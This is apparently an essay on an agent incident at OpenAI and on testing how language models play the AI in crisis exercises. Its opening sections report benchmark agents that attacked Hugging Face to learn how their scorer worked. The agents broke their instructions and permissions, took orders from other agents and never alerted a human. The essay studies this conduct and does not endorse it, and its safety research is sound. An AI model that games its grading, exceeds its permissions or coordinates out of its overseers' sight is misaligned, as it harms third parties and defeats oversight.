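In July 2026 a large group of AI agents behaved as if they had a goal that nobody had meant to give them. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation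 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Neither was a model organism. The trouble began with impossible tasks. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

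Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI gave much the same account in August and called the behavior reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents already had a way to produce the secret strings within hours, but they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had found the string by the wrong route. The instructions had warned them about other routes, and they had read the benchmark's published description. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the strings.

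METR had models label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore because the chance was there | 44 |
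| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30. These figures are rough. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, the model behind about one in twenty of the agents. METR also noticed that its analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about.

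The disagreement with OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks. A record of someone else's attempt might contain a solution and might also show how the scorer had judged that attempt, so METR found it hard to tell which the agents wanted. On both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing grade. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and they were in fact pursuing the grade instead of the task.

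### Compared with the goals people choose

In written accounts of the games, the AIs wanted to survive, to gain power within ethical limits, or to see humanity flourish under someone better than the current government. Players sometimes had them get past the labs' safety tests, but only as a step toward a larger goal. No account mentions an AI whose only goal was a good score. The Treacherous Turn comes closest, but its AI has to take over the world to get its score. The agents in July, by contrast, broke into a real company to get a benchmark result. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

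People sometimes have the same motive. A student might break into an office to read the marking scheme, and plenty of managers have learned to pursue a target instead of its purpose. But the student wants the grade to get a job or a parent's approval. The agents expected their runs to end once they had submitted their answers, so nothing further seems to have depended on the mark. If this is a difference in goals, it is that the agents cared about a mark that led to nothing else.

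The agents also did not behave as human role-players tend to assume a threatened AI would. Several took risks that would probably make them fail their own task so that the others could learn something. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others whose budgets had nearly run out and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that still had a very large budget was reluctant at first, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It expected the scorer to fail it anyway, so it had little to lose. Another agent, which still hoped to pass, removed its own experiment minutes before submitting because the risk to its result was too high. Both decisions make sense if the agents were protecting their scores, but the sacrifice makes little sense for a character whose main aim is to stay alive.

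In other ways the agents looked like a large, rather hasty human organisation. One agent took over the notes of another agent with the same task and sent out hundreds of assignments, which others divided further. The group developed signals for holding or vetoing an action. When the agent in charge of a shared file went silent, another agent looked up how the group had handled this before, announced a countdown and stepped in. Agents that caused false alarms apologised to the board.

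The agents also had scruples, but these seldom changed much about what they did. One agent asked the others for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another refused because it would be social engineering, even though the group was already using a system it had broken into. Another agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

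Human role-players could act out most of this, but one person could not run 1,200 agents at once, some of which object, give up or misunderstand each other.

### Where the goal came from

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely later. In another, the interface offered no way to follow the instructions, and the agent went far outside its permissions to do so and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over part of a training run that contributed to the research model. It also suspects that the improvised board grew out of training in which models cooperate through an official tool.

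This is the best evidence so far for a trained preference that nobody designed. The agents had explicit instructions to use only one route, and hundreds of them broke those instructions in much the same way, so they were probably not just playing the part in their prompt. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation rests on OpenAI's review of its own records.

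Other findings fit the role-play account better. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The messages on the board also worked rather like a new prompt, in which an agent that had started the test alone was now part of a team. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined it, and METR notes that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions.

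A trained tendency that some settings bring out and others suppress would explain both sets of findings. Settings affect people this way too, since many who would never steal alone will do so in a crowd. A role card in a crisis game is yet another setting, so an organiser can't predict from the incident what a model will do with one. Hardly anyone will be able to test the research model in such a game, because OpenAI has restricted access to it.

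### Acting for itself and playing a villain

The agents in July did things their instructions forbade, whereas a role card for a rogue AI invites such behaviour. If a model copies itself to a hidden server in a crisis game, it is doing what the organisers asked, so the move is weak evidence of what it would do if copying itself were against the rules. The designers of the automated oversight game gave the same warning. A refusal to play a villain, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's in that game, also doesn't show that a model will behave well under pressure.

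If a model does bring a preference for high marks into a crisis game, that preference may not show up in the fiction at all. The adjudicator is the closest thing to a scorer, so a model that had learned to satisfy scorers might write plans that this particular adjudicator finds convincing, and learn from each ruling what to write next. The fictional AI could then look cunning or gentle depending on what the adjudicator seemed to enjoy. This is a guess, but in the simulated race between AI companies the players' conduct also followed the scoring. Human role-players adjust to their audience too.

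An organiser who wants something closer to the July agents could leave the villain out of the role card. The card would make the model the company's ordinary research assistant and give it simulated tools, a deadline and a task that can't be done within the rules. Whether it cheated, asked for help or reported failure would then be more its own response than a villain's plot would be. It might still recognise the set-up as a game. Most models would probably report that the task is impossible, which would leave the people playing the government with little to respond to.

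A human role-player could also take on this goal. Anyone who has read METR's report can write "get the highest possible mark from the safety evaluators, whatever it takes" on a card, and organisers who roll dice for the AI's values could add it to their list. It would be a good addition because it leads to an AI that does serious harm without wanting power. As far as the published accounts show, people hadn't thought of it, and the idea came from the behaviour of real AI agents. But those agents were working on their own tasks, so no model had to play the AI role to produce the idea.

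Shanahan and colleagues argue that once a chatbot can send email or move money, it hardly matters to the victim whether it was only playing a part. ExploitGym was an exercise too, and its players reached real servers. An organiser who gives the AI role to a model should have it send its moves to the facilitator as text, and give it no working tools that reach outside the game.

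## How to test the claim

A team that already runs loss-of-control exercises could test whether language models bring non-human strategic thinking to the AI role. *Human vs. Machine* shows that comparing human and model players is practical, but its players chose from a fixed menu and its models were told to imitate people. The test needs free-text moves, models that can play the AI as they see fit, and some human players trying hard to be unusual.

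### Players and tests

All players get the same scenario and the same role card. They fall into four groups:

- human experts, such as safety researchers and former officials, who play the card as they normally would
- human experts whom the organisers tell to play as strangely as they can while still pursuing the goal on the card
- several language models from different companies, which get the card and no further advice
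- one of those models with an added instruction to play the AI as a typical person would

Some experts are told to play strangely because ordinary role-players may think of an odd plan and drop it so that the exercise seems plausible. If one extra sentence of instruction gets people to make the same moves as a model, the organisers don't need the model for those moves.

The added instruction tests whether a model can distinguish human play from its own. If the model plays the same way with and without the instruction, its difference from people is probably a habit that would appear in any role. If it plays like the experts only when asked to, it can predict to some extent what people would do but plays differently by default.

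The imitating model would be a cheap but probably bad substitute for the human experts. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate how many real people a model's simulated answers can stand in for. Roughly, they take questions that people have already answered and find how many simulated answers can be used before the margin of error becomes too narrow to include the real average. On American opinion questions, the best of eight models was worth about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, all eight were worth about 20 or fewer. Nobody has the human answers needed to repeat this calculation for the AI role.

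Live games take different courses after the first turn, which makes later moves hard to compare. The organisers can avoid this by giving every player the same updates. Each player writes an opening plan, responds to news that the safety team has found a suspicious file, and then responds to a shutdown order. This removes the live opponents, who are much of the point of a crisis game, so the organisers should then play out the most interesting plans in a few full games.

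A comparison of this size is affordable. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers to write one idea each, had a model write ideas on the same topics from the same instructions, and collected 298 blind reviews from 79 researchers. At the rates they list, the fees come to about $27,000. Their model wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic and submitted only the best. A crisis test should avoid giving the model this advantage by having each run produce one plan, as each person does.

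Each sense of "non-human" needs its own test.

| Sense | Test | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in frequency | Compare how often models and ordinary experts make each move | The gap is clearly larger than the gap between two groups of experts | The gap is about as large as between two groups of experts |
| Difference in repertoire | Look for workable moves that no expert made | Models make such moves more often than a fresh group of experts does, and the experts playing strangely don't find them | The experts playing strangely find them too, or the moves rest on errors |
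| Difference in goals | Change or remove the goal on the card | A model keeps pursuing an end that no expert pursues, whatever the card says | The model's ends change with the card, or experts pursue them too |
| Likeness to real AI | Ask players to forecast what real AI agents did in incidents they haven't read about | Models forecast better than experts | Experts forecast as well or better |

### Hiding who wrote the moves

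Judges have to rate the moves without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, and the wording can give this away. Si and colleagues had a model rewrite every idea in the same style and format, and one of them then checked by hand that nothing was missing from the human ideas. In a small trial, expert judges could tell the AI ideas from the human ones only half the time, no better than guessing.

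Crisis moves need an even more careful check, whether models or people wrote them. A rewriting model might turn a strange plan into a familiar one, which would remove the unusual thinking the test is meant to detect.

The organisers should also measure whether the blinding worked. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written proposals and 72% of human-written ones. Two AI reviewers made no mistakes, so a language model may be a poor blind judge even when people can't tell from the wording who wrote a text. *IdeaTaste* (2026) includes this check in its review form, where reviewers mark each document as a real paper, AI-generated or unclear. Half the documents are real papers and half are AI-generated, so a reviewer can't do well by always giving the same answer.

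Asking judges to tell a model from a human doesn't measure non-human thinking. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), twelve skilled chess players tried to spot a chess system built on a language model. They detected one version 39% of the time, worse than guessing, although it had not trained on records of human moves. They detected another version, which received the position as a summary in words, 72% of the time, and the paper suggests that the summaries gave its play a recognisable style. A judge who spots the model in a crisis game may likewise have noticed a style that comes from how the game was presented to it.

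The judges then sort the moves into kinds, and the results depend on how fine those kinds are. If the judges treat renting servers through a shell company and renting them under a stolen identity as different moves, nearly every plan is new, but if they treat both as "gaining resources", hardly any plan is. One workable rule is to treat two moves as the same if the other players would have to respond in the same way. The organisers should fix the rule before anyone sees the moves, and report whether a finer or coarser rule changes the result.

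### Distance, spread and new moves

Suppose the ordinary experts open by cooperating 40% of the time, bargaining 30%, hiding the AI's abilities 20% and copying the AI to outside servers 10%. Player A is a model that makes the same four moves 83%, 8%, 6% and 3% of the time, as in the earlier example of how RLHF narrows a model. Player B makes them 36%, 27%, 18% and 9% of the time. In the other 10% of runs, it makes a fifth move that no expert made, such as handing its own shutdown switch to a rival company's AI.

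The simplest measure of difference is

distance = ½ × the sum over all moves of |player's share − experts' share|.

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the player and the experts have no moves in common. For Player A, the differences are 43, 22, 14 and 7 percentage points, which add up to 86, and half of that gives a distance of 0.43. For Player B, they are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 10 points, which add up to 20, so the distance is 0.10.

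The spread measures, in bits, how varied the moves are. It is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over all moves, where *p* is each move's share. Two equally common moves give a spread of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The last column of the table is the share of runs with a move that no expert made.

| Player | Distance from experts | Spread in bits | New moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary experts | 0 | 1.85 | 0% |
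| Player A | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0% |
| Player B | 0.10 | 2.13 | 10% |
| Random choice among the five moves | 0.30 | 2.32 | 20% |

Player A only makes moves that people make, with less variety than two equally common moves would give, yet its distance from human play is four times Player B's. Player B plays like people in nine runs out of ten and in the other makes the fifth move, which none of them made. An organiser who wants the AI role to surprise the other players should prefer Player B, provided the fifth move makes sense.

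The proviso matters because a player who rolls a five-sided die beats Player B on all three measures. Judges can use the measures to find moves worth examining, but they still have to decide whether a move would work. The test should therefore include a random player, whose moves the organisers can draw from everything the other groups wrote.

Tests of whether play looks human can also mislead. *A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared chatbots with tens of thousands of people in classic economic games. It repeatedly drew one choice by a chatbot and one by a random person, and counted the one more common among people as more human. ChatGPT-4 did better on average than a random person. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the test with other models, and GPT passed in every game.

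By this test, Player A would look more human than a random expert 53% of the time and less human 10% of the time. Player B would look more human 32% of the time and less human 42%. Mei and colleagues point out that a player who always makes the most common human move can never lose this test. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model plays the way a group of people does.

These figures describe single moves, but a plan is a combination of moves. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) develops a measure for surveys that a crisis test could borrow. It pairs each real respondent with the simulated respondent whose full set of answers is most similar. It then takes the distance that 95% of these pairs fall within and divides it by the same figure for real respondents paired with their nearest real neighbours. A result well above 1 means that the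 model failed to simulate some kinds of people. Pairing each simulated respondent with the nearest real one instead shows whether the model simulated kinds of people who don't exist.

Scoring the two directions separately distinguishes a narrow player from a strange one. In Kumagae and Kaneko's invented examples, a model that crowds into the middle of the human range scores 2.06 for missing people and 0.55 for inventing them, while a model that lies partly outside the range scores 2.17 and 2.24. In two real surveys of Americans, all six models missed people. In the main tests, they did worse than a program that drew each answer separately at the rate real people gave it, so matching each answer's frequency is a low bar. With only 60 human games, the 95% figure would depend on the three or so most unusual ones, so the organisers should also report the median.

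### How many people

A move counts as new only because nobody in the sample made it. If 5% of people would make a certain move, the chance that none of 20 players makes it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 60 players, the chance is 5%. Across a dozen past exercises with one person playing the AI in each, it is 54%, so "nobody has ever done that in our games" is weak evidence that a move is new.

Detecting rarer moves takes far more players. If 1% of people would make a move, there is a 55% chance that none of 60 players will make it, and it takes about 300 players to bring that chance down to 5%. If none of 60 experts makes a move, an organiser can claim only that probably fewer than one expert in 20 would make it.

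People also keep making new moves. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next person will do something nobody has done yet is roughly the number of moves that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of players. If 60 experts produced six one-off moves, the next expert would have about a 10% chance of making a new one. Player B's 10% would then match the rate expected from one more human expert. This didn't show up in the worked example because the experts there had only four moves.

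Chance affects the distance too. If two groups of 20 people came from the same population and split 40/30/20/10 on average, the distance between them would typically be about 0.2, or about 0.12 with 60 people in each group. Player A's 0.43 is well above both figures, but Player B's 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

The organisers should therefore split the ordinary experts into two halves at random and measure the distance between them before looking at any model. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, shows why this baseline is needed. Two real samples of 100 people scored 0.99 for how closely their answer distributions matched, but only 0.56 and 0.53 on two other parts of the audit's scale, where a model can score higher than real people.

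### How many runs

More runs don't make up for having too few players. If a model cooperates in 83 of 100 runs, the margin of error is about 7 points. With 1,000 runs at the same rate, it falls to about 2, but the result still describes only one player. League and Dawson compare this to using a biased scale, where repeated weighing doesn't correct the error.

Mei and colleagues note that the variation among their human subjects was between people, while a chatbot's variation between runs was more like that of one person asked repeatedly. Player A's narrow spread might therefore look ordinary compared with the spread of a single expert who plays several times. Asking ten or so experts to write three plans each would allow that comparison.

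Six models count as at most six independent players, and probably fewer because they learned from much the same text. Even if they were independent and all six made a move that no expert made, the true share of similar models that make it could be as low as 61% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Runs of a single model can still differ a good deal. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models a version of the Taiwan crisis from *Human vs. Machine* and asked for recommendations in free text. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results are out of date, but the method is still useful.

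Each model answered the same prompt 20 times, and the researchers scored how much each pair of answers differed, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms scored 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. The researchers took a score of 0.25 or higher as a sign of a real difference in meaning, and all five models showed such differences.

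Scores based on wording can exaggerate the difference between two plans, so the judges' sorting should decide whether the strategies differ. Shrivastava and colleagues print two answers by GPT-4 that scored 0.73, among the most inconsistent in the study. One recommends talks through the United Nations, stronger defences for the task force and withdrawing the damaged destroyer. The other recommends a closed session of the UN Security Council, a hotline and $200 million for automated defences. A judge might well put both under "talk and strengthen defences".

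They also turned the randomness off and reworded the prompt 20 times without changing its meaning. The answers still varied by more than simple paraphrasing would explain, about as much as they did with an unchanged prompt and a little randomness. A move that appears under only one wording reflects the wording more than the model, so a designer with 100 runs per model would learn more from running ten wordings of the role card ten times each than from running one wording 100 times.

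The model also has to stay the same throughout. League and Dawson recommend using one fixed version and varying one feature of the game at a time, such as whether players choose from a menu or set their own goals. Storing the model locally prevents its developer from updating it halfway through, but rules out the most capable systems, which companies don't release for download.

### Errors that look original

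A model that misunderstands the game will make moves that nobody else makes. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), small language models played a new strategy game and kept attempting illegal moves. Even after the prompt stated that players can't train units in an occupied city, attempts to do so made up as much as 75% of a model's invalid moves. When limited to legal moves, the models still did worse than a player choosing legal moves at random.

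The models' choices depended strongly on an option's position in the list, which had nothing to do with the game, and the option to end the turn always came last. If any part of the crisis test uses a menu, the organisers should shuffle the options for every run. Larger models would surely make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they may still make some, because a crisis game with house rules is new to them too.

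The organisers can test a suspicious move by supplying the missing fact and running the game again. For example, the safety zone that ChatGPT declared in the Arctic exercise could have been a ploy or a mistake. If the model stops declaring the zone when the prompt includes the relevant treaty text, it had probably made a mistake. If it still declares the zone and writes in its private notes that the claim is false but will slow NATO down, it is bluffing.

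If the model declares the zone again without mentioning the problem, the result is unclear, because the small models in the strategy game also ignored a rule they had been given. Judges should not count such a move as original. People make mistakes too, so their odd moves should get the same check.

### Moves from published scenarios

A move can seem new to judges because they haven't read the story it came from. Si and colleagues' reviewers rated the AI-written research ideas as more novel than the human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, then asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it, and the researchers who wrote the earlier work confirmed this. The 50 documents included four proposals that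 Si and colleagues had published as examples, and two of those were among the 12.

A crisis test therefore needs two panels. One rates the moves without knowing what is being tested, and the other looks for earlier sources of the moves. The second panel should know the published scenarios, the accounts of earlier exercises and a good deal of science fiction. It should also look for sources of the human players' moves, because the players read the same things.

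Software can help with part of this, but only on the original text, before anyone removes the style. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, but only for the openly published OLMo models. For models whose training data is secret, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) searches a large part of the public internet instead.

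Neither method would catch a plot that a model had borrowed and retold in new words. *CopyBench* (2024) comes closer because it also measures overlap in events and characters. It counts how many texts pass a threshold instead of averaging the overlap, since most texts overlap very little and a few overlap a lot. Gupta and Pruthi found that automated detectors missed copied research ideas even when the researchers had told a model to plagiarise, so the human readers are still necessary.

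A model that makes a move with a published source isn't showing non-human thinking, because a person has already described the move. If no human role-player ever makes that move, the model is still useful to the organisers as a well-read player.

### Judges who prefer the familiar

Judges may also reject a good move because they have never seen anything like it. In the research on Verbalized Sampling, raters found typical answers more helpful, which suggests that this could happen, though nobody seems to have measured it for crisis moves.

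One precaution is to have judges rate whether each step of a plan could work before they rate how much the plan surprised them. A plan with sound steps and a high surprise rating is worth testing in a full game with live opponents. If a judge rates nearly every surprising move as unsound, including those of respected experts, the organisers should doubt that judge's ratings.

The organisers can also include moves that they already know to be possible or impossible. Real AI agents have done things that sound far-fetched, such as attacking a company to learn how a test was marked. The organisers could adapt a few of these actions to the scenario and mix them with plausible-sounding plans that experts know to be impossible. A judge who rejects the real actions and accepts the impossible plans is favouring moves that sound familiar. This works only with judges who haven't read the reports of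 the real incidents.

### Testing for goals

To test for a difference in goals, the organisers vary the card. Some players receive a stated goal, some an opposing goal, and some a card with the goal left blank. The updates then offer trade-offs. For example, the developers might offer to double the AI's computing power if it accepts a monitor that reads its reasoning, or an engineer might offer to keep a backup copy of the AI if it gives up a contract.

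The judges should infer each player's goals from what it gives up and ignore its explanations, since a model can invent a plan after the fact. Mei and colleagues similarly inferred goals from choices, and found that the chatbots acted as if they were maximising an even average of their own and their partner's payoffs. People also gave some weight to their partner's payoffs, but they varied more and were harder to predict.

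If a model is generous more often than people are, that is a difference in how often players show a goal, because plenty of people are generous. To show a different goal, a model would have to keep making sacrifices for something that no expert makes sacrifices for, whatever the card or wording. A pattern that changes with the card or wording is more likely to come from the prompt.

Even with a blank card, the words "you are the AI" may bring out a stock character. A second version of the card could make the player the head of a company, with the same powers and choices. If the model makes sacrifices for the same odd thing in both roles, the behaviour more likely comes from its training than from the character. If it does so only when it plays an AI, it is probably following a stereotype, which people may share.

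### Forecasting what real agents did

To test for likeness to real AI, the organisers can rewrite an incident report as a situation that stops just before the agents acted. The players see a short list of possible next steps, including the one the agents took, and give each a probability.

A standard way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the sum, over all possible steps, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the step happened and 0 if it didn't. With four possible steps, a player who gives 70% to the one that happened and 10% to each of the others scores 0.12. A player who gives 70% to a dramatic escape that never came and 10% to each of the others scores 1.32. Spreading the probability evenly scores 0.75.

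The incidents must have happened after each model's training data ends, and the human experts must not have read about them. Models would have to play without web search. The organisers also need many decisions from several incidents, since one lucky guess can decide the result of a short test. One long report can supply a dozen decisions, but they are closely related, so a player who understands one will tend to get the others right.

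A model from the same company as the agents may forecast them better because its training was similar. That would be a reason to use it, since the claim is that models have this kind of likeness to the agents. The organisers should then check whether the advantage holds for incidents involving another company's agents.

A player who forecasts well may still not play the AI realistically. They might know that a real agent would quietly cheat on its test, but stage a coup because it makes a better game. So the same players should also play the AI in a disguised version of each incident, without the list of next steps. If models both forecast the agents' behaviour better than experts and reproduce it more often in play, that is good evidence that they resemble the agents.

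No scoring rule can fix the gaps in the records. Reports describe only incidents that somebody noticed, so they omit agents that hid their tracks well, and the score favours players who expect clumsy agents. More seriously, no superhuman misaligned system exists to compare with, so a player that matches the agents of 2026 may not match such a system.

The organisers can look for signs of this by repeating the forecasts whenever new reports appear. If a player's scores get worse as the agents in the reports become more capable, that player is a bad choice for portraying a system more capable than any of them. Steady scores would be mildly reassuring, but they wouldn't show how well the player can portray a kind of system nobody has built.
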